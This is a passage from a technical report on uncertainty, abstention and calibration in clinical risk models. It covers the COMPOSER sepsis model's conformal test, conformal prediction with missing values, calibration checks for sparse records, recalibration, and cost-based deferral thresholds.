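Adding up the cosines can also make an unfamiliar patient look typical. Suppose half of a reference set points along (1, 0) and half along (0, 1). A reference case has an average cosine of about 0.5 with the others. A new patient halfway between the two groups has a cosine of 0.71 with every reference case, so the test ranks them as the least unusual, although no reference patient is similar. Keeping separate sets for septic and non-septic cases reduces this problem, but each set can still contain several distinct kinds of illness. A score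 based on only the nearest few reference cases would avoid the problem.

### Why COMPOSER rejects far more than 5% of cases

If COMPOSER's reference sets were random samples of patients like those it is used on, it would reject at most about 5% of familiar cases. A septic case would fail the septic test about 5% of the time, and COMPOSER would reject it only if it also failed the non-septic test. The same argument applies to non-septic cases. In validation, however, COMPOSER rejected 6.5% to 27.8% of predictions, depending on the unit and on whether the patient was becoming septic.

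The reference sets are the most likely reason. Shashikumar and colleagues chose cases for these sets based on how many values were missing and how badly the model had predicted them. They tried different limits for both and kept those with the highest F2 score, which combines precision and sensitivity but gives more weight to sensitivity. A non-septic case with a high predicted risk, for example, could be left out of the non-septic set.

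Ordinary new patients have not gone through this selection, so they are not exchangeable with the reference cases. Suppose 20% of ordinary cases have too many gaps to qualify, and all of these look more unusual than 95% of the reference set. If we ignore the second set, the test rejects that 20% and 5% of the remaining cases, or 24% in total. The reference cases also come from the encoder's training data. The usual procedure keeps them separate because a network may represent its training cases differently from new ones.

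The selection may well be useful. A sepsis model should probably abstain when a record is mostly gaps, and filling the gaps with the mean would otherwise help the record look ordinary. But with this selection, the 0.05 threshold is a tuning setting with no fixed error rate. Shashikumar and colleagues interpret it as 95% confidence in the cases that pass. The test would not provide that confidence even with random reference sets, because a p-value is not the probability that a patient is familiar.

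Selection by prediction error also changes what an indeterminate label means. COMPOSER can give the same label to patients whose records are unlike the training data (model uncertainty), have too many gaps (measurement uncertainty), or resemble training cases that the model predicted badly (which may be outcome uncertainty).

### Validation at two health systems

Shashikumar and colleagues used data on 515,720 patients from the University of California San Diego and Emory University. They trained COMPOSER on 80% of an initial group of San Diego patients and tested it on the remaining 20%, on later San Diego patients and on Emory patients. Intensive care and emergency department patients were in separate cohorts. Emory patients make up 73% of the total, so the external test was substantial. They excluded patients with no heart rate or blood pressure reading before predictions began, which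 removed some of the records with the most missing data.

A window is one hourly prediction for one patient. The share of windows that COMPOSER labelled indeterminate varied between cohorts:

| Unit | Non-septic windows | Septic windows |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6% to 27.8% | 12.4% to 13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6% to 16.1% | 6.5% to 9.9% |

COMPOSER rejected septic windows about half as often as non-septic ones, which is safer than the reverse. One likely reason is that staff run more tests on patients who are getting worse, so their records have fewer gaps. Across the cohorts, COMPOSER rejected every septic window for a median of only 1.1% of septic patients. In every cohort, it raised at least one alarm in the septic windows of more than 90% of septic patients.

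The main comparison was with an ordinary neural network with two layers and the same number of input features. At Emory, the results were:

| Measure | COMPOSER, intensive care | Baseline, intensive care | COMPOSER, emergency | Baseline, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.910 |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 67.0% | 94.7% | 82.1% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.043 | 0.296 | 0.038 | 0.172 |
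| Positive predictive value | 24.3% | 23.0% | 13.4% | 13.0% |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit, these rates amount to about one false alarm an hour with COMPOSER and six with the baseline. The two models' areas under the curve are much closer. These areas come from a simulated response policy in which the model issues no further alarms for six hours after each alarm, and an alarm counts as correct if it comes 4 to 48 hours before sepsis.

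About half of COMPOSER's false alarms were for patients who, within 72 hours, had another serious problem or risk, such as a suspected infection without organ failure or a need for drugs to support blood pressure.

COMPOSER also outperformed the commercial sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, on the later San Diego patients. In intensive care, it raised 0.029 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.132 for Epic's model. In the emergency department, the rates were almost the same, at 0.047 and 0.050. However, the published odds ratio and specificity imply that Epic's model caught only about 52% of septic windows there, while COMPOSER caught 80%.

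### How much of the improvement comes from abstaining

The comparison with the baseline does not isolate the effect of abstention, because the baseline lacked both the conformal tests and the weights for old values. COMPOSER's training settings also list a domain classifier, a network that developers often use to make an encoder's output similar across hospitals. A clean test would run the same COMPOSER model with and without its conformal tests.

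Abstention alone is unlikely to explain the fall in false alarms. In intensive care at Emory, COMPOSER raised an alarm in 9.3% of non-septic windows and the baseline in 33%, a difference of 23.7 percentage points. COMPOSER rejected at most 27.8% of non-septic windows in any intensive care cohort. Abstention could therefore account for the whole difference only if the baseline had raised an alarm in at least 85% of the rejected windows, but it did so in only a third of non-septic windows overall.

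It is also unclear how the study counted rejected windows. The test cohorts contain 4.9 million windows in the published results, while the abstract refers to more than 6 million. Removing about a fifth of the windows as indeterminate would explain the gap, but so would leaving out the training patients, who probably contributed about 1.3 million. The counting method affects the reported sensitivity, which was 78.9% in intensive care at Emory. If that figure leaves out rejected windows, and COMPOSER rejected about 13% of the septic ones, the model raised an alarm in about 69% of all septic windows.

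The false alarm rates suggest that the study treated the two models differently. COMPOSER's specificity of 90.7% implies about 9 false alarms per 100 patient-hours, but the reported rate is 4.3. The baseline's specificity implies 32, close to the reported 29.6. Rejected windows could explain part of COMPOSER's lower figure. The six-hour silence after an alarm could explain more, but it can't have applied to the baseline, because it would have limited the baseline to about 17 alarms per 100 hours. Shashikumar and colleagues report an 85.5% reduction in false alarms. The specificities imply a reduction of 72%, which is still large.

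The baseline's positive predictive value of 23.0% is harder to reconcile. Septic windows were 3% of the total, so every 100 patient-hours contained about 3 of them, and the baseline raised 29.6 false alarms in the same time. Even if it had caught every septic window, only 3 in 32.6 alarms, or 9%, would have been correct. The main text doesn't explain the discrepancy. For the Emory emergency department, COMPOSER's reported value is 13.4%, lower than the 27% implied by its sensitivity and specificity. The positive predictive values may have been calculated by counting alarms differently, so sensitivity and specificity are a safer basis for comparison. For intensive care, they imply positive predictive values of about 21% for COMPOSER and at most 9% for the baseline, a much wider gap than the published 24.3% and 23.0%.

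All these results come from stored records. Hospitals have since used COMPOSER on patients, and *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a successor that uses a language model when COMPOSER's score is in an uncertain range.

### Conformal prediction when values are missing

COMPOSER uses a conformal test to decide whether to predict. Conformal prediction, the more common use of such tests, applies the same ranking to possible outcomes and keeps those that the test doesn't reject. For a yes-or-no outcome, the result can be one answer, both or neither. COMPOSER's rule corresponds to abstaining only when neither answer fits, so a patient who resembles both septic and non-septic cases still gets a risk score.

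For a numerical outcome, such as a platelet count, the result is an interval. In the simplest version, developers hold back a calibration set of patients and record how far the model's predictions for them are from the true values. The interval for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus roughly the 90th percentile of these errors. If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time.

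Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, prove that this average coverage still holds when data are missing. As long as the method for filling gaps treats all patients alike, filled-in records are as exchangeable as complete ones. The result holds even when values are missing not at random.

But a 90% average can conceal a much lower rate among patients who lack an important test. In a simple linear model, where the outcome is a weighted sum of the measurements plus noise, the shortest 90% interval has length

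2 × 1.64 × √(βᵀΣβ + σ²)

where β holds the weights of the missing variables, Σ is their covariance given the measured ones, and σ² is the variance of the noise. As an invented example, suppose σ² is 1 and that 20% of patients lack a lactate result, which has a weight of 3 and a remaining variance of 0.4. The right interval is 3.3 units long for patients with the result and 7.1 for those without it. A method that gives everyone the same interval needs a length of 4.1 to reach 90% on average. That interval contains the truth for 96% of patients with a lactate result and only 66% of those without one. If the missing variable had a weight of 0.3 instead, its absence would hardly matter.

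Zaffran and colleagues found the same failure with a more flexible method, in which a neural network predicts the 5th and 95th percentiles and the calibration set is used to correct them. The network received a missingness indicator for every variable, but as more values went missing, its intervals barely widened and their coverage fell.

Calibrating separately for every pattern of missing values isn't feasible, because ten variables have 1,024 possible patterns and COMPOSER's 34 vital signs and laboratory tests have about 17 billion. Zaffran and colleagues instead hide values in the calibration set to match what the new patient is missing. If that patient lacks only lactate, their exact method keeps the calibration patients who have everything else, hides lactate for all of them, imputes it and measures the model's errors. The prediction interval then reflects how well the model predicts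 without lactate.

The exact method discards calibration patients who are missing any variable that the new patient has, which may leave few patients when many values are missing. The nested method keeps every calibration patient and hides the variables that the new patient is missing. Many calibration patients then have more missing values than the new patient, so the intervals tend to be too wide. Its guarantee also assumes that outcomes become more spread out when fewer variables are known.

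Zaffran and colleagues hid 20% of the values at random in six standard data sets. Both methods reached 90% coverage for every pattern checked, while the ordinary method fell far below 90% for its worst pattern in three of the data sets. The researchers also predicted platelet counts for 28,855 trauma patients from seven variables. The new methods brought coverage closer to 90% for each pattern and shortened the intervals on average. This was a fairly easy test, because only 7% of values were missing and the evaluation left out seven patterns with 200 patients or fewer.

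The proofs for both methods assume that values are missing completely at random, which is rarely true of laboratory tests. Hiding recorded lactate results tests how the model performs without lactate only in patients whose doctors ordered the test. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proposes two more methods whose proof requires the same assumption, although their intervals kept the intended coverage in simulations where the assumption was false.

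Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, claim a guarantee for all three kinds of missing data. They fill the gaps in the calibration set by multiple imputation, hide values to match the new patient, and reweight the calibration patients to correct for the remaining differences. In their experiments, the intervals were much narrower than those of earlier methods with the same aim. In a hospital, the guarantee would still depend on plausible imputed values and accurate weights, and developers can't check either against test results that nobody measured.

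*Beyond Imputation* (2026) notes that guaranteeing coverage for every pattern of missing data can also make the prediction sets too wide to be informative. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration patients with the same pattern, because with fewer, even the largest error among them is not a limit that can guarantee 90% coverage. When there are fewer than nine, the interval has to include every possible value to keep the guarantee, which amounts to abstaining.

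## Checking calibration when measurements are missing

Like the average coverage of conformal intervals, overall calibration can hide errors among patients with gaps in their records.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of septic shock for each of 1,000 patients. Staff measured 800 of them often, so their records are dense. The other 200 have sparse records.

| Records | Patients | Predicted events | Observed events | Observed risk |
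|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 800 | 80 | 64 | 8% |
| Sparse | 200 | 20 | 36 | 18% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

Overall calibration is perfect, but the model overstates the risk by 2 percentage points for patients with dense records and understates it by 8 points for those with sparse ones. If the unit reviews everyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%, it will miss all 200 patients with sparse records.

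If the model abstains on the sparse records, those 200 patients no longer receive an inaccurate risk estimate of 10%, but the errors in the two groups also no longer cancel out. The remaining 800 patients still have a predicted risk of 10% and an observed risk of 8%. Developers therefore have to check calibration separately among the patients for whom the model makes a prediction.

### Measures of calibration

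A reliability diagram shows calibration across the range of predicted risks. Developers sort patients into bins by predicted risk, often ten, and plot each bin's average prediction against the share of its patients who had the event. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. In the example, the diagram for all patients has a single point, which is on the diagonal. Separate diagrams for the two groups would each have a point off the diagonal, one at 8% and the other at 18%.

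The calibration intercept a and slope b summarise the same comparison in two numbers:

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

Here logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which reverses the logistic function. A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a model has fitted chance patterns in its training data. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, the event occurs in 25% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% and in 75% of those with a predicted risk of 90%. Statisticians usually estimate the intercept again with the slope fixed at 1, and a positive value then means the predicted risks are too low overall. In the example, this intercept is 0 for all patients, −0.25 for the dense group and +0.68 for the sparse group.

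The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

where n_b of the N patients are in bin b, o_b is their observed risk and p_b is their average predicted risk. The ECE in the example is 0 because all the patients are in one bin. Grouping them by the density of their records instead gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 percentage points. Some papers compare the model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right, so their figures are not directly comparable with ones based on predicted risk.

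The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and how well the model separates patients, but most of it often comes from outcome uncertainty. The model in the example scores 0.0900. A model that gave the correct risks of 8% and 18% would score 0.0884, so an 8-percentage-point error for a fifth of the patients changes the score by less than 2%.

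A Gaussian process outputs a curve with intervals, so it needs a different check. Developers withhold known readings and count how many fall inside their 95% intervals, after adding the measurement noise σ² to the variance. They should count separately by the time since the last reading. If the intervals contain 97% of 900 readings that follow short gaps but only 77% of 100 that follow long ones, overall coverage is still 95%. They should also report the width of the intervals, because a model that always returned the prior distribution, whatever the readings, could also have 95% coverage.

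### Calibrated risks and scores that rank errors

A clinician who reads "10%" needs that number to be calibrated, but an abstention rule that withholds the 50 least certain cases out of 1,000 works as long as the model ranks the cases correctly by certainty. A model can be calibrated without ranking cases correctly, and vice versa.

Suppose a previously calibrated model is changed so that it doubles the log-odds of every risk. A 10% risk becomes 1.2% and a 90% risk becomes 98.8%, so the model is no longer calibrated. But the order of patients by closeness to 50% stays the same, so a rule that uses this closeness as its uncertainty score would still withhold the same 50 cases. By contrast, the model in the dense-and-sparse example is calibrated overall, but it gives every patient a risk of 10%, so its predictions cannot rank them. A count of missing values would identify the patients with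 the largest calibration error, even though it is not a probability.

To test an uncertainty score, developers check whether errors become more common or larger as the score rises. For yes-or-no answers, they can calculate the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Finding that the score rises when data are missing is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the model makes more errors on those cases or that the score rises by the right amount.

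### Checking the gaps that already exist

Calibration checks should begin with patients whose records have real gaps. Developers can group patients by the number of measurements in the last day, how old the latest result is for each important test, and which tests are missing. There are too many possible patterns to check each one, so developers need to choose a few groups before looking at the outcomes. A reasonable first split might be between patients with a lactate result from the last six hours, those with an older one, and those with none.

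Estimates of observed risk are imprecise in small groups. With 36 events among 200 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 24%, which excludes the predicted 10%. With 4 events among 20 patients, it would run from about 8% to 42%, which includes 10%. Hourly predictions do not solve this problem, because 48 predictions for one patient share most of their data and often the same outcome. The intervals therefore have to be calculated with patients, rather than predictions, as the independent units.

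A regression can use all the patients at once:

logit(observed risk) = logit(predicted risk) + c₀ + c₁ × gap

where "gap" could be the hours since the last lactate result or an indicator for a sparse record. If the model is calibrated whatever the gap, c₀ and c₁ are both 0. In the example, c₁ is 0.93 for the sparse-record indicator.

Developers can run these checks without knowing the missing values, because the hospital knows whether an untested patient died. The checks are harder for outcomes that require a test. Under the Duke definition of sepsis, for instance, an untested patient cannot count as septic.

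Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, made this comparison with real records of 11,362 intensive care stays. Staff measured lactate within the first 24 hours in 5,752 of them. Delord fitted a model of in-hospital death to these patients, using age, sex, type of unit, heart rate, level of consciousness and four routine blood results, but not lactate. When applied to the 5,610 patients without a lactate result, the model predicted that 12.3% would die, and 10.3% did, a difference of 1.95 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17).

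This model overstates the risk of untested patients, which is the opposite of the error in the invented example. Doctors had ordered lactate for patients who were sicker in ways the model's inputs did not capture. For example, 78% of the tested patients were on a ventilator, compared with 44% of the untested ones. When a test is missing, the predicted risk can therefore be too high or too low, depending on why staff did not order it.

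Imputing lactate did not help. Delord estimated its distribution from the tested patients, averaged the predictions of a model that included lactate over that distribution, and got an error of 2.00 points. The reason is that, for a patient with other measurements x,

∫ P(death | x, lactate, tested) × p(lactate | x, tested) d(lactate) = P(death | x, tested)

The left side is the average prediction with imputed lactate, and the right side is the risk for a tested patient with the same other measurements. Imputing lactate from x alone therefore treats the untested patient as if a doctor had seen a reason to order the test.

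In a simulation, Delord varied the reasons for testing. When the decision to test depended only on the model's inputs, however strongly, the predicted risks for untested patients had no average error. When it depended on signs of illness outside the model, the average error was 5.25 points. Supplying the true value of the missing test reduced the error only to 2.79 points, because the decision to test contained information that the result did not. Developers can look for this problem by checking whether recorded facts outside the model, such as ventilation, help predict who gets tested.

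This is direct evidence about calibration in patients whose measurements were actually missing, but it concerns only the average risk. It doesn't show whether the error was larger for high-risk patients. It also applies most clearly to models trained on tested patients. A model trained on everyone could learn a different risk for those without a lactate result.

### Removing values on purpose

Developers can remove values from dense records to compare predictions for the same patient with and without a test result. They can remove a quarter, half and three-quarters of the values at random, and repeat the calibration checks at each level.

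A model with less information should rank patients less well, but it can still be calibrated. In the report's first lactate example, a model that gives all patients with only an old lactate value their average risk of about 10% is calibrated, even though it cannot pick out the one in five whose lactate has risen. A model that carries the old value forward and gives them all a risk of 4% is miscalibrated, because it underestimates their average risk.

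Zhou, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Foundation Models for Clinical Data*, ran a removal test on MIMIC records. Their model describes a patient by a probability distribution over possible states of health, which can widen when data are missing. They compared it with a version that uses a single state and with an autoregressive model, which learns by predicting the next item in a record. At test time, they masked an increasing share of the data types, such as clinical notes, scans and structured records. The areas under the ROC curve were:

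| Model | None masked | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution over states | 0.861 | 0.842 | 0.816 | 0.772 |
| Single state | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| Autoregressive | 0.835 | 0.802 | 0.768 | 0.712 |

The distribution's advantage over the single state grew from 0.015 to 0.029 as more data went missing, but these figures measure ranking, not calibration. Zhou and colleagues report one ECE per model, 0.041 for the distribution and 0.068 for the single state, rather than one for each level of masking. The results therefore don't rule out that the model is well calibrated on full records but overconfident when 75% of the data is missing. Also, the gaps were artificially introduced into real records, and the training data had similar gaps.

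Random removal is an easier test than real missingness. It takes values from sick and healthy patients equally often, so a gap gives no information about the patient. It also tends to leave other readings nearby. If developers remove half of a patient's hourly readings independently, the chance of losing all 12 in a given 12 hours is 1 in 4,096, whereas a real patient can easily go 12 hours without a lactate test. Finally, like hiding values in conformal methods, random removal covers only patients who had the test, and Delord's data show that these patients differ from those who didn't.

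A harder check removes values that clinicians would have been likely to leave unmeasured. Developers can use the record, including facts that the risk model does not use, to estimate each patient's chance of having a given test, and then remove results mostly from patients whose chance was low. They should remove results from the same blood sample together, because an hour with a pH but no lactate may be rare in practice. Developers can also copy the pattern of gaps from a patient at a different hospital onto a record with few gaps. Neither method can reproduce a decision based on something nobody recorded, such as how the patient looked, so these methods can supplement checks on real gaps but can't replace them.

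### Changes in the sampling pattern and tests elsewhere

Missingness shift can do harm even if the amount of data stays the same. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Domain Generalization under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, using a neural network that sorted smartphone sensor recordings into six activities. They kept 20% of the readings in every condition and changed only which ones they kept. The network learned from readings at random times, with all sensor channels measured together, and the method filled gaps with zeros.

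| Readings in the test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random times, all channels together, as in training | 79.9% |
| Regular times | 81.0% |
| Different times for each channel | 68.9% |
| Mostly near the end of the recording | 61.1% |
| More readings for some channels than for others | 54.1% |

In a further test, each activity had its own sampling pattern during training. When the link between pattern and activity was stronger, the network relied more on the pattern and made more mistakes when the pattern pointed to the wrong activity. This is an extreme version of what happens when a risk model learns which patients doctors test instead of how ill those patients are.

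Their remedy is to create four versions of each training record, each with different readings removed, and train the network on the version where it performs worst. Together with separate training on the values and the sampling pattern, this raised the lowest accuracy in the table from 54.1% to 74.9%. The study used real sensor signals with artificial sampling patterns and involved no patients.

Kim and colleagues also used intensive care records from the eICU database. A model that received only the pattern of measurements, without their values, predicted death much better than chance, but did markedly worse in other regions of the United States. In tests on regions left out of training, their method increased the average area under the ROC curve from 0.797 to 0.825. Regions differ in their patients, treatments and testing practices, so this result can't be attributed to sampling alone.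 Kim and colleagues didn't measure calibration in either experiment. If the network in the sensor test remained as confident while its accuracy fell by 26 points, its calibration would have been very poor.

A test at another hospital should therefore repeat the calibration checks by group, first with the model unchanged and then after any recalibration. One good result elsewhere isn't enough. In *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on one research cohort to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition, then tested them on two others. In the first, from Australia, the areas under the ROC curve were 0.90 to 0.92, almost as high as in the original cohort, and most models stayed reasonably well calibrated.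 In the second, OASIS-3, the areas fell to between 0.69 and 0.72, and calibration worsened for every model. OASIS-3 had a higher share of healthy participants as well as different missing data, so the study does not show how much of the decline came from the missing data.

### Wider uncertainty when imaging is absent

Several systems raise their uncertainty when a whole type of data is missing. Anthonio, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI*, simulated 1,000 patients with health records, imaging and clinical text. Their network summarises each source as a bell curve with its own variance and combines the curves using

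combined variance = 1 / (sum of 1/variance over the available sources)

The average standard deviation was 0.741 for patients without imaging, 42% higher than the 0.521 for those with it. Removing a source makes the sum in the formula smaller, so the standard deviation must increase if the other sources stay the same. The size of the increase implies that imaging supplied about half of the sum. It does not show whether predictions without imaging were wrong more often.

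Another result from the same study suggests that they may not have been. Patients at rural and primary care facilities lacked imaging 45% of the time, compared with 10% at large referral hospitals, and the model's average uncertainty was about 15% higher for them. Anthonio and colleagues interpret the higher uncertainty as a sign that the model underserves these patients, but it was right slightly more often for them (85.5%) than for the referral hospital patients (82.6%).

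They also report an ECE of 0.096 on 300 patients in ten bins, but do not report it separately for patients without imaging. With so few patients, even a perfectly calibrated model of the same accuracy could show an ECE of up to about 0.05 by chance. Their only result for missing imaging is that uncertainty rose in simulated data.

Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues use an explicit rule that starts with the entropy of the predicted probabilities and increases it according to how important the missing types of data usually are for the prediction. They tested the rule on 882 real validation cases. Without it, dropping the most uncertain cases left 88% of the total and raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. With it, 86% remained and accuracy rose by 3.8 points. This gain in accuracy is better evidence than a rise in uncertainty alone, but the rule also withheld about 2 percentage points more of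 the cases, which could explain some or all of the extra gain. A fair comparison would keep the same share of cases both times. The test also measured accuracy rather than calibration, and a better ranking of errors would not make the predicted probabilities calibrated.

### Language models that answer without the key fact

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) also ran removal tests on language models that answer medical questions. They used about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They had a language model remove from each question the fact that mattered most for the answer, and they added an option to abstain.

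Human annotators judged whether an expert would abstain on each of a sample of 49 incomplete questions, and said yes for 38. The Qwen models in this part of the study abstained on 5 of those 38 (13%) and on 2 of the other 11 (18%). Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily. However, the counts are very small, and they give no sign that the models abstained more readily when annotators thought an expert would.

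Abstention rates varied widely in the full test. GPT-4.1 never abstained, although removing the key fact from AMBOSS questions lowered its accuracy from 82% to 65% when it reasoned step by step without worked examples. In the same setting, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 66% of incomplete AMBOSS questions and 56% of complete ones. On MedQA, it abstained on 71% of incomplete questions and 60% of complete ones. Its high abstention rate therefore mostly reflects a general tendency to abstain, whether or not the key fact is missing.

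The study also measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets, which list the answers a model cannot rule out. Adding an option to abstain enlarged these sets more than removing the key fact did. Some of that increase is an artefact, because the abstention option counts as another possible answer. For GPT-4.1-nano on AMBOSS, the average set grew from 5.71 to 6.71 options, an increase equal to the one option added.

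The instructions to make a best effort and select the correct answer may also have discouraged the models from abstaining. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The study measured accuracy, abstention and set size on exam questions, not the calibration of risks for real patients. It still gives a good reason to test abstention by removing necessary information, since GPT-4.1's high accuracy on complete questions did not lead it to abstain on incomplete ones.

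### Recalibration and the data it needs

Recalibration replaces each predicted risk with a corrected one. It requires patients with known outcomes who were not in the training data, ideally from the hospital that will use the model. Checking the corrected risks requires a further set of patients.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T:

new risk = logistic(logit(p) / T)

With T = 2, a risk of 10% becomes 25% and a risk of 90% becomes 75%, which corrects the earlier model, whose slope was 0.5. Temperature scaling needs the least data because it estimates only one number. But it leaves a risk of 50% unchanged, so it can't correct a model whose predictions are generally too high or too low.

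Platt scaling estimates both an intercept and a slope:

new risk = logistic(a + b × logit(p))

Logistic recalibration can shift all the predicted risks as well as make them more or less extreme. It needs more patients than temperature scaling, and enough of them must have the event, since 1,000 patients with five events give only a rough estimate of the slope. If data are scarce, developers can fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept.

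Isotonic regression assumes only one thing about the shape of the correction, that a higher original risk can't lead to a lower new one. Suppose three groups of equal size have predicted risks of 5%, 10% and 15% and observed risks of 4%, 12% and 9%. The observed risk falls between the second and third groups, so the method pools them and gives both 10.5%. This flexibility requires much more data. If a pooled group has 100 patients and 10 events, the 95% interval for its risk runs from about 6% to 17%, and a correction based on many such groups will partly reflect chance variation.

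None of these methods can fix the dense-and-sparse example, because each uses only the original risk and would give all 1,000 patients with a risk of 10% the same new risk. Recalibrating by group solves this by fitting a separate correction for each group. Subtracting 0.25 from the log-odds of patients with dense records gives them a risk of 8%, and adding 0.68 for those with sparse records gives them 18%. Delord recommends the same approach for patients with and without a selectively ordered test. Each group needs enough events, and for small groups developers can move the correction closer to the overall one so that it depends less on chance.

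### When test-ordering changes

A correction for sparse records depends on which patients have them. Suppose the hospital starts requiring nurses to request a full set of blood tests for anyone who looks unwell. Of the 200 patients who would have had sparse records, 100 now have dense ones, and 30 of those 100 go into septic shock. Assume that the extra tests change neither the patients' outcomes nor the model's original prediction of a 10% risk.

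| Records | Patients | Events | Observed risk | Original risk | Risk after by-group recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 900 | 94 | 10.4% | 10% | 8% |
| Sparse | 100 | 6 | 6% | 10% | 18% |

Overall, the patients are as ill as before, but the corrected risks are now worse estimates than the original ones in both groups. The old correction triples the risk of patients with sparse records, because the sickest of them have moved to the other group. An abstention rule based on sparse records would now withhold predictions for the patients at lowest risk.

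A hospital can track how often staff order each test and what share of patients falls into each group, which lets it notice such a change before the outcomes are known. In this example, the share with sparse records halves from 20% to 10%. That drop means the correction needs checking, but the hospital needs outcomes to work out a new one.

Wen, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Online Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting via Uncertainty-Driven Dual-Expert Calibration*, correct a model's forecasts continuously as new data arrive. They leave the original model unchanged and train two small correction modules, one for familiar cases and one for uncertain ones, so that unusual cases don't distort the correction for ordinary ones. "Calibration" in their title means adjusting forecasts of future measurements, not making probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecast can be compared with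 the next measurement as soon as it arrives, but a hospital may wait days or weeks for a patient's outcome. In the example, once 100 patients with sparse records have known outcomes under the new rule, the 95% interval for their risk runs from about 3% to 12%. The hospital can then reject the old correction to 18%, but can't yet decide between the original 10% and the true 6%.

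## Setting the abstention threshold and measuring its effect

When a model should abstain depends on the consequences of errors and deferrals and on how many cases clinicians have time to review, as well as on calibrated risks.

### From costs to thresholds

In the simplest version, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs α. Kompa and colleagues give this as a standard loss for training a model that can abstain. If a patient's risk of an event is p, answering "yes" has an expected cost of 1 − p and answering "no" has an expected cost of p. The model should therefore abstain when even the better answer costs more than α:

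min(p, 1 − p) > α

Under Chow's rule, abstaining has a loss of α and a wrong answer has a loss of 1. With α = 0.2, the model predicts "no" below a risk of 20% and "yes" above 80%, and abstains in between. If α is 0.5 or more, it never abstains, because the expected loss of the better answer is never more than 0.5.

Missing a case of septic shock usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a hospital needs to assign a separate loss to each error. If p is the probability of septic shock, the expected loss is p × C_miss for not alerting and (1 − p) × C_false for alerting, as in the waiting policy of Soleimani and colleagues. Deferring has a fixed loss, C_defer.

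Deferring has a lower expected loss than staying silent when p is above C_defer / C_miss, and a lower expected loss than alerting when p is below 1 − C_defer / C_false. If the losses are 10 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral, the thresholds are 0.5 / 10 = 5% and 1 − 0.5 / 1 = 50%. The system then stays silent below 5%, defers between 5% and 50%, and alerts above 50%.

| Risk | Silence | Alert | Deferral | Cheapest action |
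|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Silence |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | Deferral |
| 40% | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.5 | Deferral |
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.40 | 0.5 | Alert |

Without the option to defer, the system would switch from silence to alerts at a risk of 1/11, or 9.1%, where silence and an alert each have an expected loss of 0.91. Deferral is therefore worthwhile only if its expected loss is less than 0.91. If that loss is 0.8, the range of risks at which the system defers shrinks to between 8% and 20%.

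C_defer is the hardest cost to estimate, because it includes clinicians' time, the delay and the harm from any mistakes they make on deferred cases. The thresholds are correct only if the predicted risks are calibrated, including for patients with gaps in their records.

### Why distance from 50% defers the wrong patients

Many systems measure confidence by how far the predicted risk is from 50%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the entropy of the prediction and the probability of the more likely outcome rank patients in the same order. This order agrees with Chow's rule when both kinds of error are equally harmful, but not when a missed case is more harmful than a false alarm. The disagreement is serious for rare events because few patients have a predicted risk near 50%.

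In this invented example, a calibrated model sorts 1,000 patients into four risk groups, and 47 of the patients have the event. The costs are the same as before.

| Risk | Patients | Events | Cost per patient without deferral | Saving from each deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

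If clinicians can review 50 cases, a rule that selects the patients closest to 50% sends them the 30 patients at 40% and the 20 at 60%. Review saves 0.10 for each patient at 40%, but it adds 0.10 to the cost for each patient at 60%, because the alert was already the right action for them. The total saving is 30 × 0.10 − 20 × 0.10 = 1. Reviewing 50 of the patients at 10% instead saves 20.

The damage is greater if the system also treats every risk below 50% as a "no". It then predicts "no" for all 150 patients whose risk is 10%, with an apparent confidence of 90%, but 15 of them have the event.

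A better score for ranking deferrals is the smaller of the expected losses from silence and from an alert, which here is min(10p, 1 − p), where p is the patient's risk. The score is highest at a risk of 9.1%, where the two losses are equal.

### Limits for unfamiliar patients, thin records and staff time

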